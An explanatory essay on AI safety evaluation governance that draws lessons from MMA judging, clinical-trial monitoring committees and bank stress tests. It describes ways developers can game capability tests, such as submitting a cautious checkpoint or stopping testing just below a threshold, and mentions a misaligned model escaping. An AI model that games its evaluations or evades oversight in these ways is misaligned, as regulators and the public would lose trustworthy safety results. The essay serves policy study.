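Fighters can't alter what the judges measure, whatever they learn during a fight. Under the rules in the California State Athletic Commission's *Mixed Martial Arts Officials*, judges score the effect of strikes and grappling first, and consider aggression and control only if those are even. Deliberately avoiding contact is a foul, which limits how much a leader can coast. A developer can alter what an evaluation measures by training on questions that resemble the test, submitting the best of several attempts, or entering one checkpoint and releasing another.

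Knowing the score may still help a fighter exploit the rules. If an accidental foul ends a three-round bout after the second round, the fighter who is ahead wins. An injured fighter who knows they are ahead has a reason to say the injury is too bad to continue. Similarly, a company whose latest score is just below a threshold has a reason to declare the testing finished.

A safety regulator is more like the referee than the judges, because the referee can stop a bout to protect a fighter who is winning on points.

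### Pass marks, outsiders and small numbers

A safety threshold applies to each model's own score, so a company can't meet it just by doing better than a rival. If the threshold is 60 hacking tasks and two models solve 70 and 65, both need stronger protection. A regulator would also see the higher score as a sign of danger, while customers and rivals would see it as a sign that the model is capable.

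In Aoyagi's tournament, both contestants put in the same extra effort, so the gap between them stays the same. A developer working towards a pass mark has no opponent to cancel its effort, so each improvement moves it closer to the mark. Its effort should still be greatest when a little more work could decide the result, but the simple rule linking total effort to the shape of the cost curve no longer holds exactly.

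Contest organisers also had no reason to punish a high score. A regulator might respond to one by stopping a training run or, in Belfield's proposal, requiring more post-training on different data. Because a high score could only help the contestants, the experiments can't show how often people would hide a score that might prevent a launch.

Outsiders have a stake in AI results that they rarely have in a tournament. Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model from the public after internal tests showed how well it found software flaws. On 7 April 2026, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the heads of five major banks about it, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The banks had systems to protect, though they were not competing with Anthropic. Likely victims may therefore need to know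 a result even when publishing it would speed up rivals.

There are also too few developers for the statistics that contest researchers use. Suppose that telling a regulator about a worrying result doubles the chance that a company changes its run, from 30% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 42 runs with disclosure and 42 without. Five companies with two large runs a year each would take more than eight years to supply them, and runs by the same company wouldn't be fully independent.

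### Clinical trials

Medical researchers have used independent committees to monitor some trials since the 1960s. In a typical drug trial, some patients get the new drug and others get a placebo or an existing treatment. A data monitoring committee compares the groups as results come in. It then advises the sponsor, usually the drug's developer, to continue, change or stop the trial.

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends that only the committee and its statisticians see this comparison. The sponsor can still learn how many patients have joined or dropped out. If its managers knew the drug was narrowly failing, they might change which patients the trial admitted or which outcome it measured. An AI company that has seen a score of 55 can likewise change the next test, which would give outsiders less reason to trust the result.

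Even an honest committee can mislead itself if it looks at the data too often. Each look, like each repeated test of a checkpoint, adds to the risk of a false positive, which here means an apparent effect from a drug that has none. The middle column below comes from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. The right-hand column shows the risk if each look used entirely new data.

| Looks at the 5% level | Risk of a false positive in one growing trial | Risk with independent tests |
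|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

*Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* also gives a risk of 14% for four interim analyses and a final one. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, puts the risk for five interim analyses closer to 19%, but the older table reaches that figure only after ten analyses.

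The risk grows more slowly within one trial because each look includes all the earlier patients. The risk for successive checkpoints probably falls between the two columns, since each checkpoint is a changed version of the last and is often tested on the same tasks. To keep the overall risk at 5% with five equally spaced looks at one trial, statisticians would test at a level of about 1.6% each time.

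The FDA usually considers it appropriate to stop a trial for harm on less evidence than it would take to stop one for benefit. This suggests that an AI company should need less evidence to tighten security than to declare a model safe.

A similar committee could be in charge of the held-back hacking test in the invented 90-day run. Before training began, it would write down when it would check the results and which results would make it recommend a stop. The FDA suggests planned pauses before dose increases if a trial is too short for ordinary committee meetings. The nearest equivalent here would be a pause on day 70, just before reinforcement learning. If all was well, the engineers would hear only that they could continue. Otherwise they would get a recommendation and just enough evidence to act on it.

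A regulator could see more of the evaluation results than the engineers do. At an FDA meeting in 2001, a speaker said that in some cases the committee had sent interim data straight to the agency, bypassing the sponsor to protect the trial.

The comparison is weaker for everyday testing during training. A drug normally stays the same throughout a trial, but a model keeps changing during training, and engineers need test results to improve it. PhRMA, an association of drug companies, told the FDA that study teams in exploratory early trials must have access to the data throughout, according to RAPS. Most of a training run is exploratory in this sense. It makes sense to keep engineers from seeing the results of a held-back safety test, but they couldn't work without the results of their ordinary tests.

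Patients in a trial also usually agree to take part and come from a known group, whereas a model that escapes can harm people who have never heard of it. The committee only advises the sponsor, which makes the final decision. This is less worrying in medicine because the sponsor generally still needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug. The United States has no general law requiring such approval for an AI model.

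### Bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve estimates how much capital large banks would have left after a hypothetical severe recession. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. For years the Fed also included each bank's planned dividends and share buybacks in this estimate. It showed banks their preliminary results and gave them one chance to change these payouts before publishing the final ones. In 2014 it allowed them only to reduce the payouts, according to the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014).

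The table combines that year's results with those for 2018, from the Federal Reserve's *Quantitative Assessment Framework and Summary of Results*.

| Year | Banks below a minimum at first | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bank of America, Goldman Sachs | Revised payouts | Met the minimums |
| 2014 | Zions | No revision | Plan refused |
| 2018 | American Express, JPMorgan Chase, KeyCorp, M&T | Revised payouts | Met the minimums |
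| 2018 | Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley | Revised payouts | Still below, allowed on conditions |
| 2018 | State Street | No revision | Still below, allowed on conditions |

Banks changed their plans in eight of these ten cases. This is unusually good evidence that an interim result can change a decision, because each bank had filed its original plan before seeing the result. When OpenAI pauses a run, outsiders have no earlier plan to compare with the decision. The Fed also published the ratios under both the original and revised payouts, so a bank could not hide its original plan.

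The original plan may still exaggerate the effect, because a bank that expects a second chance can ask for a generous payout and cut it only if the Fed objects. Goldman had to resubmit its plan again in 2015 (Fortune, 2015), which would fit this strategy, though the bank may have misjudged the Fed's estimates instead.

The stress test result also mattered because the Fed could reject a bank's capital plan. Even so, Deutsche Bank declined to resubmit its plan in 2015 and failed, and Fortune reports that Santander had increased a US division's dividend the year before despite failing. A regulator may have similar trouble getting an AI developer based abroad to comply.

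There is some evidence that the tests made banks safer. Brattle's *Suzanne Steele Authors Article on Stress Testing and Bank Business Patterns* describes a study that compared US banks around the size thresholds for testing and found that stress testing led banks to move out of riskier assets.

*Gaming the test?*, from thenote.app, summarises a study of the European bank tests in 2021 and 2023. The study found that banks improved their capital ratios before the tests, especially the banks that went on to do badly. A developer might similarly prepare one unusually cautious checkpoint for its assessors. Unannounced assessments, one of the options that Charnock and colleagues consider, would make that harder.

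Letting banks build the test creates another problem. According to Central Banking's *Banks tend to game stress tests, Fed economists say*, the economists Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs found that banks tend to "model their stress away" when they design their own models. International banking rules limit how much a bank can gain from its own risk estimates. Its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it needs, must be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes that AI companies likewise disclose their own risk scores alongside standardised ones.

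The Fed has also proposed publishing more about the models and scenarios behind its tests. A supporting statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025) argues that this would build confidence in the test's fairness and let the public help improve it. Barr (2025), a Fed governor, dissented in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warning of gaming and "illusory comfort". In a statement published in April by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr had predicted that banks would object to models that overstated their risks and keep quiet about those that understated them. The proposals were still under review when the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that year's results.

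The banks' experience supports giving an AI developer its result privately and allowing one limited response before publication. If a regulator's test gave a score of 65, for example, the developer could narrow its planned release or strengthen security, and the public would later see both the original and the revised plan. The regulator would keep the test questions secret. It would also need results from several developers because, as Mehta points out, a single developer can't see that the same weakness has appeared elsewhere.

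The main difference is that a bank's correction works by simple arithmetic. Suppose a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would end the imagined recession with $4.4 billion of capital. Cancelling $200 million of dividends raises its ratio from 4.4% to 4.6%, above a minimum of 4.5%, and the retained money can absorb losses. Retraining a model until its score falls from 65 to 58 may leave its hacking ability intact. Restricting access to the model is a closer equivalent to cutting a dividend, but it doesn't help if the model escapes or someone steals its weights.

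Mehta warns that bank-style ratios could make AI regulation look rigorous when the conditions that make those ratios useful are missing. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, and markets keep reassessing its risk, but neither check exists for an AI model's abilities. AI capabilities can also change within weeks, leaving supervisors less time than they have with banks. If capital buffers fail, a central bank can still lend to the financial system, but Mehta sees no equivalent remedy once a misaligned model has spread.
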